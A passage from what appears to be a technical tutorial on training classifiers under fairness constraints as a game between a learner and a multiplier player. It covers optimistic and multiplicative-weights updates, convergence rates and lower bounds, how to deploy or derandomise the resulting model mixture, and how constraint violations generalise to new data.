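|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | Best response | Frank–Wolfe | L/T |
| Best response | Gradient steps | Gradient descent with averaging, F smooth | L/T |
| Best response | Gradient steps | The same, F not smooth | 1/√T |
| Optimistic follow-the-leader | Gradient steps that already use yₜ | Nesterov's accelerated method | L/T² |
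| Optimistic follow-the-leader | Regularised leader that already uses yₜ, F with curvature σ | Nesterov's method for strongly convex F | exp(−T√(σ/L)) |

The last two rows require an x-player that moves gradually, so a learner that only trains a fresh best response in each round cannot use them.

### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update uses a guess of the next gradient, then makes a correction once the true gradient is known. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, analyse a version that keeps a second list of multipliers, z, in addition to the multipliers played each round. We write gₜ for the list of constraint violations in round t and Mₜ for the guess of gₜ.

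1. Start from zₜ₋₁ and take a step along Mₜ to get λₜ.
2. Let the learner answer λₜ, and measure gₜ.
3. Go back to zₜ₋₁ and take a step along gₜ to get zₜ.

The usual guess is the latest list of violations, Mₜ = gₜ₋₁. For exponentiated gradient the two steps then collapse into one change to the scores, which count the latest violation twice:

θₖ = η(gₖ(h₁) + … + gₖ(hₜ₋₁) + gₖ(hₜ₋₁)).

If R² bounds how far the starting point is from any fixed alternative, Rakhlin and Sridharan's regret bound is

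R²/η + (η/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ − Mₜ‖².

Setting every guess to zero gives the ordinary update, whose regret depends on the size of the violations. Using the latest violations as the guess makes the regret depend instead on how much the violations change between rounds. If the learner's mixture changes slowly, the total change in the violations stays small even when the violations are large.

When both players are optimistic, each keeps the other predictable. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, isolate the property behind this. For an optimistic version of follow-the-regularised-leader, which includes the doubled-score update above, they show that each player's regret is at most

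R/η + η Σ(change in its payoffs)² − (1/4η) Σ(change in its own choice)²,

where R is now the logarithm of the player's number of options. Rescale the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. One player's payoffs then change by no more than the other player's choice did, so each positive sum is at most the sum of the opponent's squared movements. With η = 1/2 both coefficients equal 1/2, and when the two regrets are added, the movement terms cancel. The total is at most 2(R₁ + R₂) for every T. For N models and m constraints this gives

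gap ≤ 2(log N + log(m + 1))/T.

With 1,000 models and 100 constraints, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 2,300 rounds. The bound for two ordinary exponentiated gradient players is about 9.6/√T, which takes about 910,000 rounds to reach 0.01. Both round counts are for rescaled payoffs, so they increase with a larger cap B.

Optimistic methods can keep the worst-case guarantee. Rakhlin and Sridharan choose the step size from the changes observed so far, which preserves the 1/√T rate, up to a logarithmic factor, against any opponent. Syrgkanis and colleagues preserve it by restarting with a smaller step size whenever the total change exceeds a threshold. An optimistic player can also have low regret against an ordinary opponent that moves slowly, but the gap depends on the sum of both players' regrets, and the ordinary player's guarantee is still 1/√T.

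### When the learner jumps between models

The fast rate needs both players' regret bounds to include the negative term that penalises movement. The bound for a best response has no such term, because a tiny change in the multipliers can make the best response switch to a completely different model.

In the worked example, the learner repeats A, B, B. The violation changes by 0.3 in two rounds out of three, so the squared changes average 0.06 per round, while the squared violations average 0.02. The optimistic bound is therefore still of order √T and is √3 times the ordinary bound.

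The run itself also gets worse. With a step of 1, the optimistic multiplier eventually cycles through 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, while the ordinary one cycles through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. This happens because the optimistic update predicts another large violation after a round of A, just as the learner switches to B. The average multiplier approaches 0.5 instead of 0.4, further from the correct 1/3, and the gap levels off at 0.017 instead of 0.0067.

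Orabona describes a remedy called prescient mirror descent. The learner still sees the current multipliers before it moves, but it minimises the Lagrangian plus a charge for moving away from its previous choice. Over a finite list of models, with relative entropy as the charge and η′ as the step size, the learner multiplies each model's probability by exp(−η′L(h, λₜ)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Its regret is at most

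log N/η′ − (1/2η′) Σ(change in the mixture)².

The negative term is back, and it cancels the (η/2) Σ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² in the multiplier player's bound whenever ηη′ ≤ 1. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and both steps equal to 1,

gap ≤ (log N + log(m + 1))/T,

half the bound for two optimistic players who move at the same time.

Another way to smooth the learner is to give each model a probability proportional to exp(−L(h, λ)/τ). The temperature τ sets how sharply the learner favours the best model, and the learner comes within τ log N of the true minimum. In the worked example with τ = 0.01, the share of A falls gradually from 73% at λ = 0.30 to 27% at λ = 0.37, while the exact best response jumps from 100% to zero over the same range. Gradient ascent with a step of 0.5 settles at λ = 0.356, where the learner uses A for the correct share of applicants, one third, and the gap is 0.0023.

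Both remedies require a probability for every available model, which is practical for a list of stored models but not for all linear classifiers. A learner with continuous parameters can instead add to the training loss a penalty on the distance from its previous parameters, but the guarantee then requires a convex problem, and approval rates are not convex. For a few hundred stored models, the linear program from the last section finds the exact saddle point, so optimistic play is more useful when the game is too large for a linear-programming solver.

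### Limits on no-regret play

No pair of players can do much better than 1/T by keeping regret low. Regret includes losses from the opening rounds, when neither player knows the payoffs. Some of that loss is unavoidable, and averaging it over T rounds leaves a term of order 1/T. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim proved a lower bound of this order in 2011, but their bound did not grow with the number of options.

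In November 2026, Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, settled how it grows when both players have the same number of options. In this access model both players choose at the same time, and each then learns the expected payoff of all its options against the opponent's mixture. They may even see each other's choices and feedback. For every deterministic pair of algorithms, some payoff matrix with entries between −1 and 1 forces the two regrets to total at least

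(1/12) × min(T, log₂ n),

where n is the smaller of the two numbers of options. Once T exceeds log₂ n, the gap of the average play is therefore at least log₂ n/(12T). With 1,024 options on each side, a gap of 0.01 takes at least 83 rounds in the worst case, and the bound for optimistic play guarantees it within about 2,800. Both bounds grow in proportion to log n, so only the constant remains to be improved.

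The proof builds the matrix while the algorithms run. Each round adds a term that leaves all earlier feedback unchanged, so deterministic algorithms would make the same choices if they faced the finished matrix from the start. The construction keeps one option on each side that would have done better than the choices made so far, and the total regret grows by at least 1/3 per round. Keeping such an option eliminates about half of the remaining candidates each time, so the construction lasts for a number of rounds proportional to log₂ n. Tsuchiya obtained the final form of the construction with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

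The argument does not apply to randomised algorithms, and whether the bound holds for them is an open question. The argument also provides little information about problems with one constraint. In that case, the multiplier player has two extreme options, zero and B, and Tsuchiya gives a pair of algorithms whose regrets never exceed 4, no matter how many models the learner has.

### Limits on any algorithm

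Limits on regret do not apply to an algorithm judged only on its final answer, because it can explore in early rounds and then discard those rounds. Its speed depends on what it learns from each round. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2024) compares several kinds of access to the payoff matrix. If we ignore the loss, the matrix for constrained learning has one row per model and one column per constraint.

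| Access | What the algorithm submits | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Best response (supergradient oracle) | Multipliers | The violations of the best model |
| One-sided oracle | Multipliers and the name of one model | Every model's penalty total, and that model's violations |
| Two-sided oracle | Multipliers and a mixture | Every model's penalty total, and the mixture's violations |

With one-sided access, a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² queries in the worst case. Kornowski and Shamir prove this for finding a linear separator, a game in which one player picks a vector from a ball and the other picks a row of the matrix. Their construction makes the rows perpendicular to one another and to every vector the algorithm has tried. Each query reveals at most one row, so after T queries on a matrix with T + 1 rows, at least one row remains unseen, and the algorithm's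 answer scores zero or less against it. Some vector in the ball would score 1/√(T + 1) against every row. Setting that score equal to ε gives T ≈ 1/ε².

Best-response access is weaker still, so the same limit applies to a loop that trains one best response per round. In this kind of game, no deterministic multiplier update can improve on 1/ε² in general. In some games, methods that rely on best responses also face a √N barrier, where N is the number of options, and this matters when there are very many constraints.

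The worst case needs more than 4T columns, so it has more constraints than rounds. With few constraints, far fewer rounds can suffice. Kornowski and Shamir point out that some convex optimisation methods, such as the ellipsoid and centre-of-gravity methods, take a number of steps that grows with the dimension but only logarithmically with 1/ε. These methods apply here because the learner's minimum Lagrangian is a concave function of the multipliers, and each best response gives its slope. With one constraint, the equivalent is bisection on λ, which halves the uncertainty with each trained model. The linear program can then mix the models found along the way.

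Two-sided access avoids the 1/ε² limit because one query can average over all the rows. The smoothed learner above makes such queries because its mixture puts some weight on every model. Smoothing the learner's minimum to within ε gives a function whose gradient changes at a rate of about (log N)/ε. An accelerated gradient method needs √(((log N)/ε)/ε) = √(log N)/ε steps to optimise it.

From the early 2000s until 2025, the best known rate for two-sided access was 1/ε, achieved by acceleration, Nemirovski's mirror prox method and optimistic play. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2025) reached Õ(ε^(−8/9)) queries for zero-sum games and Õ(ε^(−7/9)) for linear separators in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) lowered both to Õ(ε^(−2/3)) in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec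 Complexity*.

Their algorithms solve a sequence of easier games, each with a penalty for straying from a reference point, and search for the right penalty strength. The solver for these games also keeps an estimate of the payoff matrix. Any query that doesn't bring the solution closer must provide new information about the matrix, and because that information is limited, so is the number of such queries. The 2026 version gets its better rate from a new outer loop that more tightly controls the total change between successive games.

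Deterministic algorithms cannot improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Kornowski and Shamir first proved a lower bound of order ε^(−2/5) for zero-sum games, then raised it to ε^(−2/3). They build a game in which some strategy guarantees a payoff of about 1/T^(3/2), but the algorithm's answer after T two-sided queries guarantees no positive payoff. Setting ε = 1/T^(3/2) gives T = ε^(−2/3). The construction requires the number of constraints to exceed a multiple of T, and the number of models to exceed a multiple of T² log T.

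This bound does not apply to small games either. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues, 2023) notes that K queries reveal a whole K-by-K matrix, and proves that finding an exact saddle point takes at least K/2 − 1 queries. It also shows that if the entries come from a known countable set, such as fractions, a single query with suitable weights identifies the entire matrix. Approval rates on a fixed data set are such fractions. This method is impractical because it needs unlimited numerical precision, but it shows that the number of queries can differ greatly from the amount of work involved.

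Karmarkar and colleagues caution that the query savings of their new algorithms do not immediately reduce running time or memory. A lender whose rounds consist of training classifiers can't use a method that needs two-sided products over all possible classifiers, however fast it is.

### Matching the algorithms to the problem

The last column of this table shows how the number of rounds scales at ε = 0.01. It leaves out constants, logarithms of the numbers of models and constraints, and the effect of the cap.

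| Structure of the problem | Algorithms | Rounds for a gap of ε | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many constraints, learner returns only best responses | Exponentiated gradient against a best response | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| A handful of constraints m, learner returns only best responses | Bisection or centre of gravity on λ, then the linear program | m log(1/ε) | 5m |
| Quadratic term μ in the multipliers is part of the problem | Follow-the-leader against a best response, weights t (Frank–Wolfe) | 1/(με) | 100/μ |
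| Explicit list of models, too long for a linear program | Optimistic exponentiated gradient against prescient mirror descent | 1/ε | 100 |
| Loss and constraints smooth and convex in the model's parameters | Optimistic gradient steps for both players | 1/ε | 100 |
| Two-sided products available, only the final answer matters | Karmarkar and colleagues' 2026 algorithm | ε^(−2/3) | 22 |

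## Turning the run into a model to deploy

The convergence guarantee applies to the average of all rounds, which is a random mixture of every model the learner trained. An organisation can deploy that mixture, shrink it to a few models, or replace it with one deterministic model. It can also change the algorithm so that the final round converges without averaging.

### Deploying the mixture

To use the mixture, the program stores all the trained models and their probabilities. For each new applicant, it draws one model at random according to these probabilities and applies that model's decision, which is how Agarwal and colleagues define a randomised classifier. Fifty logistic regressions take up little space, but fifty large networks may not fit in memory. Cotter and colleagues note that a large mixture is also hard to analyse. A lender that has to explain a refusal needs to know which model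 produced it, so the program should log every draw.

The invented bank's best mixture uses model a (10% error, 15-point approval gap) with probability 1/3 and model b (20% error, no gap) with probability 2/3. If a would approve an applicant and b would refuse, two people with that applicant's file get different answers 4/9 of the time. A refused applicant can also apply again, and three applications give a 70% chance of at least one approval.

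The limit of 5 points holds only on average over the draw, so the actual gap depends on how often the bank draws. If it draws one model in January and uses it all year, the gap is either 15 points or zero. If it draws a model for each applicant, the gap is close to 5 points when there are many applicants. For example, if each group has 1,000 applicants and the two models disagree on 20% of them, the draws alone give the gap a standard deviation of 0.9 points. With 100,000 applicants per group, the standard deviation falls to 0.09 points.

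### Shrinking the mixture to m + 1 models

Cotter and colleagues show that a problem with m constraints never needs a mixture of more than m + 1 models, however long the run. Their procedure plays the game as usual, records the loss and constraint violations of each of the T trained models, and then solves a linear program for new probabilities p₁, …, p_T. This program minimises only the loss and limits every violation to a fixed ε, whereas the linear program in the training loop penalises the worst violation.

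If the user sets ε to the largest violation of the equal-weight mixture, that mixture is one of the candidates. The solution is then at least as accurate as the equal-weight mixture and exceeds no limit by more than ε.

The m + 1 bound holds because a linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region. In T dimensions, a corner is a point where T independent conditions hold with equality. One is that the probabilities sum to 1, and at most m are limits on violations. At least T − m − 1 must therefore have the form pₜ = 0, so at most m + 1 models have positive probability.

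Only constraints that hold with equality count towards m. Each group has two constraints, which keep its approval rate within 5 points of the overall rate. The rate can't be 5 points above and 5 points below at once, so at most one of the two can hold with equality. With ten groups and 20 constraints, at most ten count towards m, so 11 models are enough. The invented bank has one constraint that holds with equality, so it needs two models.

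The training loop's linear program also has a solution with at most m + 1 models, but the solver has to return a corner to find it. The simplex method returns a corner, while an interior-point method can stop between several equally good corners and return a larger mixture.

Shrinking makes the result cheaper to store and easier to audit, but individual decisions remain random.

### Choosing a single model

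The models in an exact saddle-point mixture are natural candidates for a single model. Agarwal and colleagues observe that each of them is a best response to the saddle-point multipliers λ†. The mixture's Lagrangian is the average of its models' Lagrangians, and an average can equal the minimum only if every model in it does. If the mixture meets every limit, it follows that

f(h) − f(Q†) = −Σₖ λ†ₖgₖ(h)

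for every model h in the mixture Q†. This is the price of dropping the randomness. Model b stays 5 points inside the limit, so choosing it costs 2/3 × 0.05, or 3.3 percentage points of error. Model a exceeds the limit by 10 points and saves 6.7 points of error.

With one constraint, at least one model in the mixture meets the limit, because the violations average to zero or less. With several constraints, each model may break a different limit, leaving no single model in the mixture that is acceptable.

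Grid search finds more candidate models by training a best response at each of many multiplier values. The user then picks the model with the preferred balance of error and constraint violation. With two groups, demographic parity needs a search over only one number, the net multiplier. With four groups, demographic parity needs a search over three dimensions and equalized odds needs six. At 20 values per dimension, that means training 8,000 and 64 million models, respectively.

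In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data but nearly matched the mixture's performance on test data. Using a single model instead of the mixture may therefore sacrifice little in practice when the model family offers many intermediate choices.

Even an infinitely fine grid can miss the best single model. Suppose the invented bank has a third model, c, with an error of 18% and a gap of exactly 5 points. Model c meets the limit and has a lower error than b. But its Lagrangian is 0.18 at every λ, while the lower of the Lagrangians of a and b never exceeds 0.167, so c is never a best response. To find such models, the program has to search beyond exact best responses, for example by saving intermediate models during training and checking each one against the limits.

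Another approach is to turn the mixture into a deterministic rule. The simplest rule approves an applicant whenever the mixture would do so with probability at least 1/2. For the invented bank, this always gives b's answer, because b has two thirds of the probability, so the rule loses the accuracy gained by mixing.

Hashing preserves more of the mixture. A hash function is a fixed rule that converts a record into a random-looking number, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The program uses model a if the scaled number is below 1/3 and model b otherwise. Identical records always get the same answer, and across many varied records the program still uses the two models in about the right proportions. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) proves upper and lower bounds on how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a random one.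 The reviews published by NeurIPS (2019) describe the paper's hashed classifiers as performing close to the random one and better than thresholding.

Hashing works badly when many people share the same record, because it gives them all the same answer. If 30% of a group have identical records and the models disagree about them, the group's approval rate will be 30 percentage points higher if hashing approves them than if it rejects them.

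Hashing can also give near-identical people different decisions, since changing an income by one dollar produces an unrelated hash. An applicant could exploit this by changing a trivial detail and reapplying. Sorting records into bins and hashing the bin number treats similar records alike, but it makes the rule coarser. On one task in the 2019 paper, according to the NeurIPS reviews, using more bins improved the group fairness measures but made the decisions less orderly.

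### Why the final round needs help

When the loss and constraints are convex in the model's parameters, the program can simply average the parameter vectors from all rounds and deploy the single resulting model. By convexity, that model's loss and constraint violations are no higher than their averages over the run.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks has no such guarantee. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, give this as one reason to want the last iterate (the choices in the final round) to converge. Another reason is memory, since storing an average in a large game requires a second copy of the strategy.

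Mixing may still be necessary even when the last iterate converges. A best-responding learner that keeps switching between a and b does not converge to either. If the learner instead sets probabilities over stored models, its last iterate can converge to one third a and two thirds b, which is still a random classifier. The limit is a single model only if the game has a saddle point without mixing, as convex problems do under standard conditions.

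Plain gradient steps fail even in the simplest convex-concave game. Let the payoff be σxy, where x is a model parameter's distance from its saddle-point value and y is the multiplier's. The saddle point is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of size α at the same time,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ασyₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ασxₜ.

The matrix of this update has eigenvalues 1 ± iασ. The imaginary part makes the players circle the saddle point. Both eigenvalues have magnitude √(1 + α²σ²), which is greater than 1, so each round also moves the players further from the saddle point. Smaller steps slow this outward movement but don't reverse it.

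With the optimistic update, the dominant eigenvalue has magnitude below 1 for moderate steps, so the spiral turns inward. With ασ = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the distances from the saddle point are:

| Rounds | Plain gradient steps | Optimistic gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.006 |

The average of the plain run's first 100 rounds is only 0.26 from the saddle point, because points on opposite sides of the circle partly cancel.

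Capping the multipliers keeps them bounded but doesn't make them converge. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that plain multiplicative weights drifts to the boundary of the allowed region in zero-sum games.

### Popov's theorem

Leonid Popov proved in 1980 that optimistic gradient steps converge to a saddle point in any smooth convex-concave problem that has one. The step size η must be below 1/(3L), where L is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, the same measure of smoothness as in the Fenchel game. Many later researchers proved weaker versions without knowing of his result. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) gives the full proof.

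Write wₜ for the pair of choices that the players make in round t, and zₜ for the base point from which they step. Each round moves the base point along the gradient at wₜ, then takes a second step along the same gradient to get wₜ₊₁. For any saddle point u,

‖zₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖zₜ − u‖² − (1 − 2ηL)‖zₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖² − (1 − ηL)‖wₜ − zₜ‖² + ηL‖zₜ − wₜ₋₁‖².

Only the last term, which comes from the error in predicting the new gradient with the old one, can push the players away from u. The proof then has three steps.

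1. The distance ‖zₜ − wₜ₋₁‖² also appears in the previous round's inequality, with the coefficient −(1 − 2ηL). Adding up the rounds leaves −(1 − 3ηL), which is negative exactly when η < 1/(3L).
2. The total of all squared movements is therefore finite, so the movements shrink to zero. The base points also stay within a bounded region, so some subsequence of them converges. The update leaves the limit of that subsequence unchanged, and only saddle points have this property.
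3. Now take this limit as u. The players come arbitrarily close to it at some round, and the summed inequality prevents them from moving far away again. The whole sequence therefore converges to it.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the game with payoff σxy, where L equals σ, the iterates still converge with step sizes up to about 0.58/L.

The last iterate can take longer to converge than the average. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last iterate of optimistic gradient steps has a worst-case gap of order 1/√T, and that this rate is tight. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the last iterate and 100 for the average. Anchoring, which adds a gradually weakening pull towards the starting point, improves the last iterate's rate to 1/T, the best that any method using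 only gradients can achieve in general.

### Optimistic multiplicative weights

Popov's argument does not carry over directly to multiplicative updates, which change each weight in proportion to its current size. When gradient steps shrink to zero, the players must be near a saddle point. But multiplicative updates can also shrink because a weight is close to zero, even if that weight should grow.

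In June 2026, Orabona proved that optimistic multiplicative weights nevertheless converges to a saddle point in smooth convex-concave problems on simplexes, the sets of probability vectors. The proof again requires a step size below 1/(3L), with L now measured in a norm suited to simplexes, and positive initial weight on every option. Earlier proofs needed further assumptions, such as a unique saddle point in a matrix game.

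The key lemma shows that the iterates can't keep returning close to a point where a better option has zero weight. If they did, all iterates after a sufficiently late visit would stay near that point. But there the better option's weight grows by at least a fixed factor every round, so it can't remain close to zero.

Orabona had worked on the problem on and off since 2022 and found this argument with ChatGPT. Direct prompts failed, although the model suggested the right approach. Orabona then wrote up everything known about the problem, including an inequality that compares the iterates with an arbitrary point instead of a saddle point. Given that document, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a correct proof.

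The theorem gives no rate, and Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that no rate can hold for all games of a given size. For every sufficiently small δ, they construct a game with two options per player in which the saddle-point gap is still a constant after 1/δ rounds. At equilibrium, one player chooses its second option with probability only δ/(1 + δ).

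The delay comes from accumulated scores. In the early rounds, that player's first option does better, so its score builds up a large lead. The lead is still there when the opponent's play reaches its equilibrium value, so that player's weights barely move and the opponent overshoots. The two players' strategies then follow long loops that shrink only slowly.

Optimistic gradient steps avoid this backlog because they store the current weights instead of a running total. Once a weight reaches 1, the projection discards any further evidence in its favour.

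Lazarsfeld and colleagues work out how slow convergence can be in games with a unique equilibrium that gives every option positive probability. They track an energy function that measures the distance from equilibrium. This function is almost flat near the edge of the simplex, so each round there reduces it very little. If δ is the smallest equilibrium probability, the number of rounds needed grows like e^(1/δ) in the worst case. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 485 million for δ = 0.05.

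The size of the cap B therefore also affects convergence. Exponentiated gradient divides B between the constraints and a spare coordinate. In the invented bank example, the optimal multiplier of 2/3 is 1/6 of B when B = 4, but only 1/150 when B = 100. A cap that is too large pushes the equilibrium towards the edge of the simplex, where convergence can be slowest.

Keeping the round with the smallest measured gap avoids some of the delay. For games with two options per player, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the best round so far has a gap of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on δ. The choices in that round can still be far from the equilibrium.

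Slow convergence doesn't affect all methods that keep a full record of past payoffs equally. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, study a variant of regret matching that has no step size to tune. Regret matching plays each option in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used it. They prove that the variant's last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium, and under a condition on the payoff matrix, the gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. The condition held in all 184 random games where they could measure the limit.

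### Playing the average

A different solution is for the players to use their running averages in every round. The 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues introduces a procedure called A2L that does this with any no-regret algorithm:

1. Ask the algorithm for its next choice, xₜ, but do not play it.
2. Play the average of x₁, …, xₜ, and observe the resulting payoffs ūₜ.
3. Compute uₜ = tūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁), and give uₜ to the algorithm.

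When both players follow the procedure, step 3 recovers exactly the payoffs that the unplayed choices would have produced. For example, if the learner's first two choices have violations of 0.20 and −0.10, the multiplier player observes their average, 0.05, in round 2 and computes 2 × 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.10. The algorithms therefore behave as they would without the procedure, and the last iterate is the original run's average. A2L gives a last-iterate gap of order (log d)/T when applied to optimistic multiplicative weights with d options per player.

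The recovery step works only if payoffs are linear in each player's choice, which is true for mixtures of models but not for general convex losses. The program still has to compute an average, so A2L does not help with neural networks that can't be averaged.

A2L is useful when every round affects real people or money. Cai and colleagues point out that if only the final answer matters, a trivial alternative is to run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and play the average in round T.

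### When players see only their own payoffs

In constrained training, one program usually measures every violation. Convergence is harder when two separate systems learn during live use and each sees only the payoff of the action it took. Fiegel and colleagues prove that the last iterate's root-mean-square gap cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4) here, while the average iterate can reach T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes about 100 million rounds with the last iterate and 10,000 with the average.

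The problem is that payoffs can become less informative as play converges. In some games, all of a player's options are equally good against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so the player cannot tell from its payoffs which strategy is right. Suppose the opponent is at distance t^(−1/4) from equilibrium in round t, and the player must detect a difference of size ε in the payoff matrix. Each round provides information proportional to ε²t^(−1/2), so T rounds provide about ε²√T, which is enough to detect the difference only if ε is at least about T^(−1/4).

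Fiegel and colleagues match the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, with a simple schedule. Both players explore by running a standard learning algorithm in about one round in every √t, and otherwise play the best strategies found so far. A shared random number, drawn once at the start, synchronizes their exploration. If the players can observe each other's actions, they can estimate the payoff matrix directly and recover the faster T^(−1/2) rate.

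*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the T^(−1/4) rate with high probability when players choose from general convex sets. The method builds on A2L and estimates the missing payoffs from small random deviations around the average. Last-iterate results also exist for constrained decision processes, where the learner is a policy.

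### Which option suits which use

For lending, hiring and other decisions that a person can challenge, a single deterministic model is usually the best choice. The mixture is still worth computing to measure how much error that choice adds. For the invented bank, using b alone adds 3.3 points. If that is too much, the bank should first try a more flexible family of models, which may contain a model between a and b. The next option is a hashed mixture, provided that few applicants share a record and the bank can defend treating near-identical people differently.

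When a system makes many decisions that each matter little, such as choosing which items to show on a page, the shrunk mixture is simpler and loses no accuracy. The system should draw a new model from the mixture for each decision. It should not use a mixture when it makes only a few large decisions, because averaging over so few draws offers little protection against a bad one.

In convex problems, the averaged parameters give one deterministic model with the full guarantee, so there is little reason to wait for the last iterate, which converges more slowly. If storing the average takes too much memory and the equilibrium may lie near the edge of the simplex, optimistic gradient steps are safer than optimistic multiplicative weights.

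The last-iterate theorems above don't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. The practical choice is to save snapshots during training, measure each one's loss and constraint violations, and deploy the best one that meets the limits. For systems that learn while in use, A2L suits linear payoffs that the players can observe in full, and the explore-or-exploit schedule suits players that observe only their own results.

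## Checking the constraints on new data

The saddle point is computed from training records, but the limits are meant to protect future applicants. A mixture that exactly meets a 5-point limit in training will often exceed it on new applicants, and with a flexible model it can exceed it by a lot. Suppose a classifier memorises every training label. In both groups, it approves everyone in the training set who repaid and refuses everyone who defaulted, so it satisfies equalized odds perfectly on the training set. Because there is no violation to penalise, the multiplier player leaves every multiplier at zero, however unequal the classifier's mistakes are on new applicants.

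### Three sources of error

Agarwal and colleagues trace the shortfall to three sources. The training set is only a sample of the population, the cap B limits the penalty for a violation, and the program stops once neither player can gain more than ν. More computation reduces the errors from the cap and from stopping early, but reducing the sampling error requires more data.

Their main theorem adds sampling terms to the earlier bounds on error and violation. Let Q\* be the most accurate mixture that meets every limit on the whole population, n the number of training records, and nⱼ the number of records behind the jth average. For most families of classifiers, with high probability, the trained mixture's error on the population is at most

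error of Q\* + 2ν + (a term of order 1/√n),

and it exceeds limit k by at most

(1 + 2ν)/B + (a term of order 1/√nⱼ for each average in the constraint).

The violation on new data therefore depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. A parity constraint compares a group's approval rate with the overall rate, and the group's rate is less certain because it is estimated from fewer people. With 10,000 records and a group of 400, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/√nⱼ is 0.05. Adding 90,000 people from other groups would cut the 0.01 to 0.003 but leave the 0.05 unchanged. Equalized odds also splits each group by outcome, so if 80 of the 400 defaulted, the rate for defaulters in that group has an error of order 0.11.

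| Source | Added to the error | Added to the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, before constants | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Cap, B = 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Stopping at ν = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The settings given earlier, with ν proportional to 1/√n and B to √n, keep the other two errors comparable to the sampling error. The worst-case number of rounds then grows as n², so doubling the data quadruples it. In the example, a bank concerned mainly with the group of 400 could lower B to 20. The cap would then add about 0.05 to the violation, as much as sampling does, and the worst-case number of rounds would fall by a factor of 25.

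The constants make the guarantee much weaker than these figures suggest. For each average, the sampling term is at least

2/√nⱼ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2nⱼ)),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails for that average. A further term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family of classifiers can fit random labels. Even without that term, δ = 0.05 gives 0.17 for the group of 400 and 0.03 for the overall rate. The theorem counts their sum twice, so it allows the mixture to exceed the limit by 40 percentage points. The formula shows how much more data would help, but it can't certify a 5-point limit.

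The sampling term counts twice because the proof assumes training against loosened limits. Without the loosening, Q\* might break a limit on the training sample by chance, and the comparison with its accuracy would fail. A lender that must meet the limit should instead tighten each training limit by the sampling term, which removes that term from the bound on the violation. The accuracy guarantee then compares the trained mixture with the best mixture that meets limits tighter than the original ones by twice the term, if one exists.

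### Giving each player its own data

The complexity term can be very large for a neural network. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) removes it from the bound on the violation by splitting the training records. The learner trains on one part, and the multiplier player measures violations on the other, called the validation set. If a network has memorised its training records, its violations still show up on the validation set, so the multipliers rise.

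The idea resembles tuning a hyperparameter such as the learning rate on validation data. In the version with the simplest proof, the multiplier player can choose only from a finite grid of settings.

1. For each setting on the grid, the learner's records alone determine one model.
2. The validation records therefore influence only the choice among these models.
3. The sampling error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models on offer, however many parameters each one has.

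Suppose the validation set contains 200 members of a group. By Hoeffding's inequality, one fixed model's measured approval rate in that group is within 9.6 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. For 100 models at once, the margin is 14.4 points, regardless of how many parameters each model has. A grid fine enough for m constraints needs a number of settings exponential in m, so the bound grows like √(m/n), up to logarithms.

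Splitting the data means that the learner minimises one function while the multiplier player maximises another, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the earlier convergence proof fails. Cotter and colleagues repair the proof by letting the multiplier player put weight on the loss as well as on the constraints. They also hold that player to a stricter standard, swap regret, which compares its results with those it would have had by consistently replacing one option with another.

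The accuracy guarantee still depends on the model's complexity, and the learner has fewer records to train on. The split also divides the small group, which is why 400 members became 200 in the example above.

In experiments on real data, Cotter and colleagues compared an even split with giving both players all the training records. They averaged 100 runs and used neural networks larger than the tasks required, so that overfitting would show. On Adult, which concerns incomes in the US, each of four overlapping groups had to receive positive predictions at no less than 80% of the overall rate. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the limit applied to true-positive rates. The test results were:

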